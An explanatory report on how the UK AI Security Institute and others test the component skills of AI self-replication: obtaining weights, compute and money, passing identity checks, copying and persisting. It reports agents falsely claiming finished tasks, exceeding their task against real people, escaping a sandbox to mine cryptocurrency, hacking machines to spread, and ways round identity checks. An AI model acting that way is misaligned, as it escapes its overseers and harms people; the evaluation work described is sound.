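# What government AI institutes have found about the component skills of AI self-replication

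## Self-replication by AI agents and the government institutes that test for it

An AI system self-replicates when it creates working copies of itself on other computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests AI models for the separate skills this would take. AISI introduced the tests in a post called *RepliBench*, which reported that the leading models of 2025 were good at obtaining computing power. They failed a simulated version of the identity check that banks require of new customers, and did badly at setting up lasting copies of themselves. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI judged models unlikely to succeed at self-replication in real-world conditions.

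Models have improved a good deal since then. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic described its own simplified tests, which had some security steps removed. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in those tests, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). AISI's scores therefore show what models could do in 2025 and are a poor guide to the most they can do today. The scores are still useful because they break the process into skills and show which ones models acquired early and which late.

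### What a copy consists of

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out multi-step tasks. The model only produces text. A program that AISI calls a scaffold turns that text into commands, runs them, and gives the model the results so it can produce the next step. If a user tells an agent to rent a server, the model might output a command to open a cloud company's sign-up page, receive the page's contents, output the entries for the form, and continue until the server is running or the attempt ends.

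Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, stored in a file. Running the model means doing arithmetic with these numbers, typically billions of operations for each fragment of a word. A working copy therefore needs both the file and a computer able to run it. One of AISI's tests requires the agent to get a set of weights running on other machines in a network, start an agent script there, and produce a copy that can do the same again.

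The size of a model's file determines what kind of computer can run it. A model with 30 billion parameters (the learned numbers) takes up about 60 gigabytes if each parameter occupies two bytes, which is more memory than most home computers have. Compression shrinks the file but usually lowers the model's quality, and the largest models are many times bigger. This is why computing power, or "compute", matters so much for self-replication. The requirement may be falling for the smallest models. Anthropic warned in October 2026 that cheap, freely available models may be months away from spreading by themselves across devices like smart TVs and ovens (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Reuters noted that models under 30 billion parameters still had trouble completing the entire process in Anthropic's tests.

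Where the weights are stored also matters. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls and sells access through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to the model and receive its answers. An agent built on a closed model can therefore run on someone's laptop while the weights stay on the developer's machines. To make an independent copy of itself, the agent would first have to copy the weights out of the developer's environment, which is called weight exfiltration. It could start a second copy of its scaffold that calls the same API, but the developer could cut off that copy's access. An agent built on an open-weight model can skip exfiltration because anyone can download the weights. Open models also trail closed ones by less than they used to. On cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open models,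 perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them.

### Malware, extra copies and self-improvement

Programs that copy themselves from machine to machine are decades old, and Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, called the AI version of the threat "less novel than it seems". An ordinary computer worm spreads in a similar way, but it follows instructions that its author fixed in advance, and it stops spreading once defenders close the weaknesses those instructions rely on. An AI agent works out its steps as it goes, so when one fails it can try something else. However, an agent is harder to copy. A worm can be tiny and run on nearly anything, while an agent making an independent copy of itself has to move its model weights and find hardware that can hold them.

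Self-replication also differs from an operator starting more copies. AI companies run many copies of the same model at once to serve their customers. People at the company decide how many to run, pay for the machines and can switch the copies off. In self-replication, the agent sets up the copy itself, and the copy may end up on a machine the developer doesn't control.

AISI's definitions of self-replication differ on whether the model acts unprompted. The RepliBench post defines autonomous replication, another name for self-replication, as a system's ability to create copies of itself that can replicate across the internet. The Trends Report describes models creating copies "without being explicitly prompted to do so". The tests fit the RepliBench definition, because they measure how well a model performs a step when told to, not whether it would try unprompted. AISI reported in 2025 that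 there was not yet evidence of models attempting to self-replicate spontaneously.

Self-replication differs from self-improvement because a copy has the same weights as the original and so the same abilities. AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, describes recursive self-improvement as AI building more capable AI without any human involvement. Burnham read that passage to MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) reproduces it in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AISI groups simplified AI research and simplified self-replication under "autonomy skills" but tests them as separate kinds of task, and a model could be strong at one and weak at the other.

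### The AI Security Institute

The UK government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* called it the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest, and said its job was to test new types of AI and establish what each new model can do. During its first year, the institute signed an agreement with its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and the two began to set up joint testing.

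On 14 February 2025, the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. This seems to have been true for self-replication, since AISI published its RepliBench results a few months later.

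AISI used to belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the Prime Minister divided that department's functions among other departments and gave responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

AISI is large for a body of this kind. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier systems (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). It tests them before and after release. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the results go to the developers, who use them to strengthen their safeguards, and to national security officials and foreign governments. Until December 2025, AISI had shared most of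 its findings only through such channels.

Developers give AISI access to their models through an API, sometimes before public release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. AISI has said that good testing needs more access than this. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the renaming, it asked for a version of each model that will help with any request, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning access, which lets a tester train the model further on a particular kind of task. The Trends Report says that AISI often has no fine-tuning access and does not always build a scaffold suited to the task. Either limitation may cause a model's score to understate what it can do.

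The institute's test methods depend on the risk. For chemistry and biology, it uses written questions, long protocol-writing tasks, and studies of how much a model helps a novice. Experts also attack the models by hand to find weaknesses. It tests self-replication with agent tasks, in which the model gets a goal and tools to pursue it. AISI writes these tasks in Inspect, its own open-source testing software, and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Where it can, it simulates outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers, so that an agent can "buy" a server without spending real money.

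Outsiders cannot fully check AISI's results. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and the Trends Report does not label individual models or companies, so readers can see the overall trend but not how a particular model performed.

AISI has also had trouble with containment. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. The agents had internet access to mirror a real attacker's tools. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs the tests, and that it was able to resume most of its testing. This was not a self-replication test, but it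 illustrates fairly directly the danger of measuring self-replication by giving an agent open internet access.

### Why test the skills separately

Safety is one reason not to test for self-replication by asking an agent to replicate. A realistic test of the full act could lead to actual replication, which AISI thinks might be especially difficult to reverse. For dangerous capabilities in general, the *Early lessons* post recommends proxies, which are safer tasks that stand in for the real one, along with evidence that the proxies are good ones.

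A single pass-or-fail test of self-replication would give every model a zero until one of them passed, so it would not distinguish a model that was far from succeeding from one that was missing a single step. AISI argues that tests should be predictive, showing how close a model is to a threshold it has not yet crossed. One way to do this is to split a hard task into sub-tasks, so that testers can see which step is holding models back and are less likely to be surprised by a sudden jump in the overall ability. RepliBench divides replication into obtaining weights, obtaining resources, copying onto new computers, and persistence, which means keeping access to a computer and continuing to run on it despite failures or attempts at removal.

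Testing skills separately can also support an inability argument, a case that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks a skill the harm would require. If replication requires every skill on a list and a model clearly lacks one, the model probably cannot replicate. AISI offers its results as evidence for such arguments, provided that its breakdown of the process is right. This condition is important because an agent may not need every listed skill. An agent built on an open-weight model does not have to steal weights, and a human accomplice could pass an identity check on an agent's behalf. Anyone using the argument has to show that the agent cannot replicate without the missing skill.

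AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score on the component tests would not prove that a model could replicate. The tests are simplified, and a real attempt would require the model to string the steps together while staying undetected. For example, an agent with an independent 80% chance of completing each of four steps, and one try at each, would complete all four about 41% of the time.

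### Success in one attempt and in ten

Language models can respond differently to the same input, so an agent may fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next. Testers therefore repeat each task and report either pass@1, the chance of success in one attempt, or pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

An agent's pass@10 can be much higher than its pass@1. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@10 is 1 − (1 − p)^10. A pass@1 of 20% then gives a pass@10 of 89%, and a pass@10 of 50% requires a pass@1 of only about 7%.

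Pass@10 is more informative when an agent can retry without being noticed, for example by filling in a sign-up form again, and pass@1 is more informative when one failed attempt would alert the people guarding a system. The headline results in the RepliBench post use pass@10. The Trends Report gives the average success rate over ten repeats of each task, which is an estimate of pass@1, so the same model doing the same tasks would generally score higher in the post than in the report.

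## How RepliBench divides replication into parts and scores them

AISI published RepliBench on 22 April 2025. It chose which skills to test by adapting fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work out how an accident or breakdown could happen. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 to analyse the launch control system of the Minuteman I missile, according to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*, and it later spread to nuclear power, aerospace and the chemical industry.

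### Fault tree analysis

A fault tree begins with an event the analyst wants to prevent, called the top event. The analyst asks what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, and continues until the remaining causes are simple enough to study on their own. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) illustrates this with a faucet that gives no water. The immediate cause is either a blocked faucet or a lack of water reaching it. In the second case, the pipe feeding the faucet may have burst, or a valve further up may have failed, and so on back to the water company. The manual recommends small steps because an analyst who jumps straight to a distant cause, such as the water company, can miss the ones in between.

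The branches of the tree meet at "gates". Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so a blocked faucet stops the water even if the pipes are fine. Under an AND gate, all the causes have to occur together. If the house also had a well, the pipes would run dry only if the well and the mains supply both failed. To prevent an event, an analyst has to rule out every cause under an OR gate but only one under an AND gate.

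Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a fault tree covers only the faults the analyst judged realistic. A finished tree therefore doesn't prove that the analyst thought of everything.

### The four capabilities and their task families

AISI calls the method behind RepliBench a modification of fault tree analysis. Most fault trees trace how a system fails, but AISI's traces what an AI agent would have to do to replicate across the internet, which is the tree's top event. AISI identified four capabilities that an agent would need. Because it would need all four, they amount to an AND gate directly below the top event.

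| Capability | What the agent must be able to do | Example of a task family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obtaining weights | Get its own weights out of a controlled environment | Weight Exfiltration: move a set of model weights to another server despite security measures of various strengths |
| Obtaining resources | Acquire the money or compute to run new copies | AWS Signup: open an account with Amazon's cloud computing service |
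| Replicating onto compute | Set itself up on new computers | Recursive Replication: create copies across a network of machines that can do the same task in turn |
| Persistence | Keep access to those computers and stay out of human control for long periods | Command & Control: build a system for directing a network of machines, following a fixed specification |

AISI split each capability into narrower skills until it reached ones it could test. Earlier studies had tested only some aspects of replication, such as whether an agent could copy weights between machines, so AISI wrote its own tests for these skills.

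RepliBench has 20 task families, each measuring one skill at different difficulties. The tasks are stand-ins for the real skills. For example, a closed model's weights stay with its developer, so the Weight Exfiltration tasks have the agent move a different set of weights.

AISI's post gives the number of tasks as 65 in the main text and 86 in the caption of the tree diagram, and doesn't explain the difference. Either total works out at three or four tasks per family. AISI tested seven models, and its chart shows the five that did best.

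AISI runs the tasks in its Inspect software, inside a sandbox with simulated outside services. An agent opening a cloud account must pass simulated email and text-message verification, and an agent trying to raise money must persuade simulated people. Every model therefore faces the same obstacles, and nobody loses real money. However, a simulated company may be easier to deal with than a real one, and AISI found that some models noticed they were in a simulation and then refused to finish the task.

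### What a score above 50% means

The best model scored above 50% pass@10 on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when AISI counted only the hardest variant of each.

On a single task, an agent can reach a pass@10 of 50% by succeeding in only about 6.7% of attempts, or one in 15, because 1 − 0.933^10 ≈ 0.5.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the calculation depends on the attempts being independent. This is a fair assumption when a tester starts each attempt afresh, but it may not hold outside the laboratory. A website might block an agent after its first failure, making later attempts useless, or the agent might learn from its mistakes and do better each time.

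AISI's figures also describe families of tasks, while the formula applies to one task at a time. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that testers should calculate pass@10 for each task and then average the results, because putting the average success rate into the formula generally gives a different answer.

A model with a 6.7% chance of success per attempt on every task in a family has a pass@10 of 50% for that family. A model that always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest has the same pass@10, but its pass@1 is also 50%. A family score of 50% is therefore compatible with any average single-attempt success rate from 6.7% to 50%. With 50 attempts per task, the first model's score would rise to about 97%, while the second's would stay at 50%.

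Whether it is reasonable to allow ten tries depends on the consequences of failure. An agent asking strangers for money can ask ten of them and needs only one to agree. Someone who wanted agents to replicate could also run ten at once and would need only one to succeed. In such cases, ten tries is reasonable and may even be too few.

Stealing weights is different because a failed attempt may alert the developer. Suppose each attempt has a 6.7% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of getting the agent caught, and the agent can keep trying until one of these happens. Its chance of succeeding within ten attempts is then about 24%, compared with 50% if it can't be caught. If every failure got the agent caught, its chance would be 6.7%.

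Persistence is even harder to measure with pass@10, because the agent has to succeed repeatedly. Milletarì and Kundu distinguish coverage, whether a model can ever do a task, from reliability, whether it does the task every time. A copy with a 93.3% chance of surviving each day has only a 50% chance of lasting ten days.

### The inability argument

AISI offers RepliBench as evidence for inability arguments. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out how to build one for cyberattacks. It defines an inability argument as one that a model could not cause the harm even if it had no safeguards. The developer starts with a harm, identifies ways the model could cause it, chooses proxy tasks for them and reports how the model did. The developer also writes down what could defeat the argument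 at each stage.

For replication, the argument goes like this:

1. An agent needs all four capabilities in order to replicate.
2. This model lacks at least one of them.
3. Therefore, this model probably cannot replicate.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute is about whether agents need all four capabilities or whether the model lacks one.

### Whether an agent needs every capability

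Goemans and colleagues advise developers to look at the easiest ways of causing harm, because a model that cannot manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. AISI's tree describes a harder route, in which an agent gets hold of its own weights, covers its own costs and has no human help. If the weights were open and a human helped, the agent could skip stealing the weights and passing the identity check. To argue that an open-weight model cannot replicate itself, a developer would therefore have to show that it fails either to copy itself or to persist, the two remaining parts.

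An agent might also take over computers instead of paying for them. In May 2026, Palisade Research tested agents on a chain of deliberately vulnerable systems. The agents broke in, transferred their own files and started copies that could continue the attack, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that one small model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, spread across computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt. The machines were easy targets, so this isn't evidence that the model could spread across well-defended ones. But hacking is a way to get compute without a bank account, and a model that fails an identity check may still be able to do it.

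A third way to avoid part of the tree is to copy only the scaffold and have each copy call the model through the developer's API. The copies would need no weights and could run on cheap servers, because the developer's machines would do the heavy computation, but they would need API access and money to pay for it. AISI's Recursive Replication tasks require each copy to serve a set of model weights, so a model that fails them might still be able to copy its scaffold.

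The developer could cut off the copies' access, but that is a safeguard, and an inability argument is supposed to work without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues use the term "control" for arguments that the safeguards in place prevent a system from causing a harm. To rule out scaffold-only copying by a capable model, a developer would probably need a control argument.

There can also be more than one way to achieve a single capability. Obtaining resources means getting "money or compute", so either is enough, and an agent that cannot get money in one way may find another. All the models AISI tested in 2025 failed the identity check, which made it harder for them to use the traditional financial system. But they were good at handling cryptocurrency transactions and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. To rule out the whole capability, a tester would have to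 show that the alternatives fail as well.

### Whether the model really lacks the skill

A low score does not always mean that a model lacks a skill. A pass@10 of 30% on a single task would fall short of AISI's 50% mark, but it means the model succeeds on about 3.5% of attempts. With 100 independent attempts, it would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The 50% mark is a convenient way to summarise results and was not a threshold for danger. To use a score in an inability argument, a developer would have to say how low it must be and how many attempts a real agent could make.

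The tester may also have failed to bring out what the model can do. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), the standard inability argument requires that the model still fail after fine-tuning on the proxy tasks, and that fine-tuning reliably bring out the relevant ability. AISI often has no fine-tuning access, so it cannot always meet this standard. A better scaffold can also bring out more ability. In a test of cyber skills, AISI spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold and raised the model's score by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model itself.

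Some failures in RepliBench had little to do with ability. AISI saw models claim to have finished a task without taking any action, skip steps that seemed ethically dubious, and end their runs early despite instructions not to. A model that refuses a step in a test might do it under a different prompt or after being trained not to refuse. An argument that a model is unable to replicate has to cover those cases because it assumes that no safeguards are in place.

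The argument also has to hold while the model is in use. *Safety Cases* lists this as a separate premise, since models can learn or be modified after release. AISI expected its identity-check result to go out of date quickly, because image generation had already improved since the test.

An inability argument doesn't require dividing replication into parts. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal 2026 literature review by miclchen, describes how the research organisation METR made such an argument for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a human about 2 hours 40 minutes half the time, a measure called its time horizon, and judged this to be well below what replicating outside human control would require. This approach avoids the problem of missing routes, because any route would presumably involve long and difficult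 work. But it depends on knowing what time horizon replication requires, and the margin can disappear quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of 12 hours.

### Component tests and end-to-end tests

Failure on component tasks can be used to argue that a model is unable to self-replicate, but AISI states that it is "not claiming that success on all component tasks guarantees end-to-end replication capability". In a real attempt, each step would start from whatever the previous one left behind, whereas the tester sets up a clean starting point for each component test.

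The separate scores would not determine an agent's overall chance of success even if it performed each step as well in a real attempt as in the tests. The 41% figure for an agent that completes each of four steps 80% of the time assumes that its failures are independent. If the same attempts fail at every step, for example because the agent sometimes misunderstands its goal, its chance of success is 80%. If no attempt fails at more than one step, it is 20%. Testers can't tell which case applies without running the steps together.

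Combining skills can also make an agent more capable than its separate scores suggest. Goemans and colleagues list such interactions as one thing that could defeat an inability argument. An agent that is bad at earning money but good at breaking into computers might use the second skill to make up for the first, and a test of earning money alone would not detect this.

AISI's cyber tests show how quickly models' ability to combine steps can improve. In December 2025, AISI reported that leading models still struggled with realistic attacks that required success at several stages. By spring 2026, two models had completed one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish, the second being OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those simulations did not test replication, but they suggest that the difficulty of combining steps may not last.

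There is therefore a strong case for end-to-end tests, which show whether the steps work together and let the agent find routes that the tester left out of the tree. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) wrote in *SOCK* that no standardised benchmark yet measured self-replication from end to end. Their own benchmark also fell some way short, because it consisted of five separate tasks, such as copying the agent's code to a neighbouring container (an isolated environment on the same network), and the agent kept no memory between tasks. They left out obtaining money and compute because these were too complex to simulate.

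The SOCK results also show that summary scores can mislead. Eight models completed 65% of the tasks between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but ranked last, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and tied for first, because the overall score also rewarded speed and efficient use of resources. AISI's count of families above 50% is easier to interpret, but it weights all families equally, even though failure in a single one could stop an agent from replicating.

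AISI wants to develop end-to-end tests in environments with realistic security, but says the complexity of real systems makes this difficult. Its ControlArena project simulates an AI company's systems and their defences. Using the real internet would be more realistic but more dangerous. In the cyber test that AISI disclosed in August 2026, agents went beyond their task in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

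The end-to-end tests of 2026 dealt with this by making the task easier. Palisade Research used machines with deliberate weaknesses, and Anthropic removed some of the security steps. Success under these conditions shows that a model can link the steps of replication together, which component tests cannot establish. Anyone arguing that such a model cannot replicate must show that it could not get past the defences that the testers weakened or removed.

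## Getting compute, money and an accepted identity

To rent a computer, an agent has to open an account with a cloud company, choose a machine and pay for it, which also requires getting money. RepliBench tests these steps under "obtaining resources". The identity check that every model failed matters mainly when the agent tries to pay.

### Opening an account and starting a machine

In the AWS Signup tasks, the agent tries to open an account with Amazon's cloud computing service. The tasks include simulated verification by email and text message, in which a company sends a code or link to the address or phone number the customer gave, and the customer uses it to confirm receipt. The agent succeeds if it completes these steps and has an account at the end.

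Email and text-message verification shows that a customer controls an inbox or phone number. It doesn't show who the customer is, or that the customer is a person, so an agent that can read the messages can pass without impersonating a specific person.

The agent then needs to start a machine. Cloud companies rent out "instances", which are virtual computers of many sizes, and the agent has to choose one that can run the model without wasting money on capacity it doesn't need. For example, a model whose weights take up 60 gigabytes fits on a single AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, with some room left for the data it produces as it runs, but it won't fit on a 48-gigabyte chip. Eight of the larger chips would also work, but would cost roughly eight times as much to rent. AISI reported that models were good at navigating cloud companies' websites and starting instances of an appropriate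 size. Later in 2025, obtaining compute and money was still the part of RepliBench that leading models did best.

AISI's explanation is that models excel at tasks with "well-defined interfaces". A sign-up page labels its fields, offers a limited set of choices and displays an error message when an entry is wrong, so the agent finds out immediately whether a step worked, and often why it didn't. Cloud companies also publish detailed instructions for starting a machine, and models have probably seen many of these in training. An agent setting up a lasting copy of itself from scratch gets much less guidance, because it has to decide what to build and may not discover a mistake until the copy stops running.

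This explanation fits most of the results but not the identity check. Submitting two pictures is about as simple as an interface gets, but the models still failed because they couldn't make good enough pictures. A clear interface helps an agent find out what a company requires, but the agent must still be able to provide it.

Real cloud companies usually ask for a payment card, often limit how many powerful machines a new customer can rent, and may suspend accounts that look suspicious. AISI's results are good evidence that models could operate a cloud company's website in 2025, but weaker evidence that a real company would have let them keep an account.

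### Paying with cryptocurrency

Payment cards are a problem for an agent because the banks that issue them check identity. Creating a bitcoin wallet doesn't require a bank or an identity check. In one of AISI's simpler tasks, the agent has to create a wallet and send a transaction.

A bitcoin wallet is essentially a pair of very large numbers, a public key and a private key. Other people send money to an address derived from the public key, and the owner uses the private key to sign payments out of the wallet. The computers that run the bitcoin network check that the signature is valid and that the address holds enough money, but they don't check who signed. Since a program can generate its own keys, an agent can hold and spend bitcoin without a bank approving it as a customer.

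The models' success with cryptocurrency transactions fits AISI's explanation about interfaces, because transaction rules are exact and the network either accepts or rejects each payment.

But a new wallet is empty, and the exchanges that sell cryptocurrency for ordinary money generally run their own identity checks. An agent without an accepted identity would therefore mostly have to earn its cryptocurrency, steal it or persuade someone to send it. It would also need a seller of compute that accepts cryptocurrency.

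Computers can earn cryptocurrency by mining, which means doing calculations for the network in return for coins. In December 2025, scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba described an experimental agent that broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science. That agent used computing power it already had access to. Mining would be less useful to an agent that had to rent its machines, because it would profit only if the coins were worth more than the rent.

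### Persuading people to give money

The models that AISI tested had "some success" at persuading simulated people to give them money, but it is hard to know how well this result applies to real people. Simulated people may be too easy to persuade because they have no savings to lose and no family to consult. They might also be more suspicious than real people, especially if the test's designers had scams in mind. To find out, the experiment needs to be done with real people and real money.

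Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at AISI, did something close to this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They gave participants in an online study a £1 bonus, then had each of them chat by text with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. A control group had a conversation about something else. Afterwards, participants could give any part of the £1 to Save the Children.

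Compared with the control group, people who talked to the model gave about 21 pence more on average, and people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The canvassers had good reason to try hard, since they earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their firm had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

These sums are small, but a program can hold many conversations at once. If a machine costs £40 a day to rent, an agent would need about 190 conversations a day, at 21 pence each, to cover the rent. The conversations in the study typically lasted ten minutes, so 190 would take more than 31 hours in total, which a program could easily fit into a day by talking to several people at a time.

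A self-funding agent would face conditions that the study didn't reproduce. The participants had signed up for a conversation, the money was a bonus they had just received, and the cause was a famous charity. Few people would give as readily to pay a stranger's server bill. An agent could lie about what the money was for, and some evidence suggests that people would not notice. In the same project's experiments on political opinions, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly people felt their partner had lied to them. The study may also understate what an agent could raise, because it had a £1 limit and real fraud victims can lose far more than that at once.

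The agent would have to keep finding new people or going back to the old ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect of the original conversation. They also note that messaging platforms use authentication and verification, which may sometimes prevent a persuasive model from reaching the people it is meant to persuade.

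### What a know-your-customer check asks for

Banks and other financial services use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a new customer is, mainly to stop criminals from moving money under false names or through accounts that nobody can trace to a person. The customer typically gives a name, date of birth and address, and shows an official identity document. For accounts opened online, the service often asks for a photograph of the document and a selfie, and compares the two faces. Many services also look for signs that the document is fake or that no live person is in front of the camera.

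A KYC check is therefore much harder to pass than the verification in the AWS Signup tasks. An agent can read a code from an inbox, but it has no face, date of birth or passport. To pass on its own, it has to invent a person and produce convincing evidence that the person exists.

AISI's task is a simplified version of this. The agent has to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of a made-up identity card that a simple simulated KYC system will accept. AISI included the task because it thought the skill would be crucial for an agent trying to use the traditional financial system.

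Every model failed, and the two fabricated cards that AISI published are crude. Models often tried to draw a card from scratch with code, but the results were far too simple to pass for a photograph of a real document. Some used image-generation models for all or part of the card, which didn't work either.

The failure was probably not bad luck, because AISI tested seven models. If each made ten attempts, and each attempt had even a 5% chance of passing, the chance of 70 failures would be less than 3%. Ten failures by a single model would be weaker evidence, since a model with a 20% chance of passing each attempt would still fail all ten about 11% of the time.

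Refusals could also explain the result, because some models in RepliBench skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious, and forging an identity card is ethically dubious. But the published cards show that at least some models tried and did it badly. AISI treated the result as evidence of the models' abilities, and concluded that they "would face significant barriers accessing traditional financial systems without human enablers".

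This conclusion covers only banks and similar services and assumes that nobody is helping the model, so it doesn't show that the models couldn't get money or compute at all. AISI's check was simple, which strengthens the conclusion, since a model that can't fool a simple system is unlikely to fool a bank. But a future pass would be weaker evidence than the 2025 failure, because a model might get past AISI's simulated system and still fail a real check that examined the document more carefully or looked for a live person.

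### The prediction that scores would rise

The RepliBench post predicted that scores on the KYC task would "substantially improve with subsequent model releases", because image generators had improved since the tests.

The reasoning is plausible because the models' weakness was in making images, and an agent can use a separate image generator for that. A better generator could therefore raise an agent's score, and make earlier results outdated, even if the agent's language model hadn't changed.

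AISI has not published a result that confirms or refutes the prediction. Its December 2025 Trends Report lists passing KYC checks among the skills that RepliBench covers, but gives scores only for larger groups of tasks. A model could score well on obtaining compute and money and still fail KYC checks. In a group of five equally weighted task families, a model that always passed four and never passed the fifth would average 80%. As of 25 November 2026, the list of posts on AISI's blog included no later results from RepliBench or the KYC task, though AISI may have repeated the test without publishing the result.

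In mid-2025, AISI named generating realistic media as one of three AI capabilities that most concerned it in connection with crime, and it was hiring researchers to build tests of such capabilities. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) describes AISI's fraud tests, which include identity theft, romance scams and the impersonation of chief executives. These tests measure how much a text-based model helps a person planning a fraud. They involve no images and no identity check for an agent to pass, so a high score wouldn't show that the 2025 result was out of date.

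*AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) reports that an agent created fake online identities in AISI's July 2026 incident. But inventing an online persona is much easier than passing a bank's identity checks.

Models and image generators have improved a lot since early 2025, so today's agents may now pass AISI's simple check. It is less clear how they would do against a real bank's check, because banks can also improve their defences.

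### When a person helps

A human accomplice could open a bank account in their own name, pass the know-your-customer (KYC) check and give the agent the login details. The agent would then need only skills that models were already good at in 2025, such as filling in forms and choosing a machine.

A person could give an agent access to money without meaning to help it replicate, since companies and individuals increasingly let agents handle money for ordinary purposes. For the Trends Report, AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the newly published tools let an agent carry out transactions, such as transferring assets or trading, instead of just reading and analysing data. AISI worked from the public listings and didn't check whether the tools could do what their publishers claimed.

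An agent with a tool like this may be using an account whose owner has already passed the identity (KYC) check. If the agent started spending the owner's money on copies of itself, that check would not stop it. The remaining obstacles would be spending limits, the bank's monitoring for unusual payments, and the owner noticing the bill.

Criminals already get past other kinds of identity checks with help from AI models. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* mentions reports that criminals have used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. The income from such a job might pay for much more compute than small donations would.

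One proposed response is to check the agent as well as the customer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes "know-your-agent" checks, in which a business verifies which agent it is dealing with, whom the agent acts for and what that person or company has authorised it to do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started work on identity and authorisation for AI agents. Many agent providers currently issue identifiers in their own formats, which makes them harder for a bank or cloud company to check.

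Such a system would probably work best against an agent that misuses its owner's account. If the owner had authorised the agent only to buy office supplies, a cloud company could see that it was not allowed to rent servers. The system would do less against a willing accomplice, who could authorise the purchase. But the cloud company would still have the name of a real person to hold responsible, which might make the accomplice less willing.

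### When an agent doesn't have to buy compute

The identity barrier also matters more for larger models. They need expensive machines for as long as they run, and large, regular payments are difficult to make without an ordinary bank account. A small model can run on cheaper hardware, so an agent might cover the cost of running copies with a modest amount of cryptocurrency.

Agents are also getting better at taking over other people's machines, as Palisade Research's agents did. A researcher quoted by Live Science said that the success rate on the full chain of steps rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

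Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that in Anthropic's tests a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Copies might spread slowly across cheap household devices, taking days to double in number.

Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would be able to complete the simplified version of the whole process by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. A model that spread this way would not need to open an account or pay a bill, so stopping it would depend on the security of the devices themselves.

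## Taking the weights, copying onto new machines and staying there

An agent that has obtained a computer still has to bring model weights to it, start a working copy there and keep that copy running. The models AISI tested in 2025 were worse at these steps than at obtaining compute. Researchers outside government have since found large improvements in copying, but have done little to test whether copies can keep running.

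### Getting the weights out

RepliBench's Weight Exfiltration tasks protect the weights with security of varying strength, including encryption in some versions. AISI reported that models still struggled to get past the more realistic defences, which implies that they could get past some of the simpler ones.

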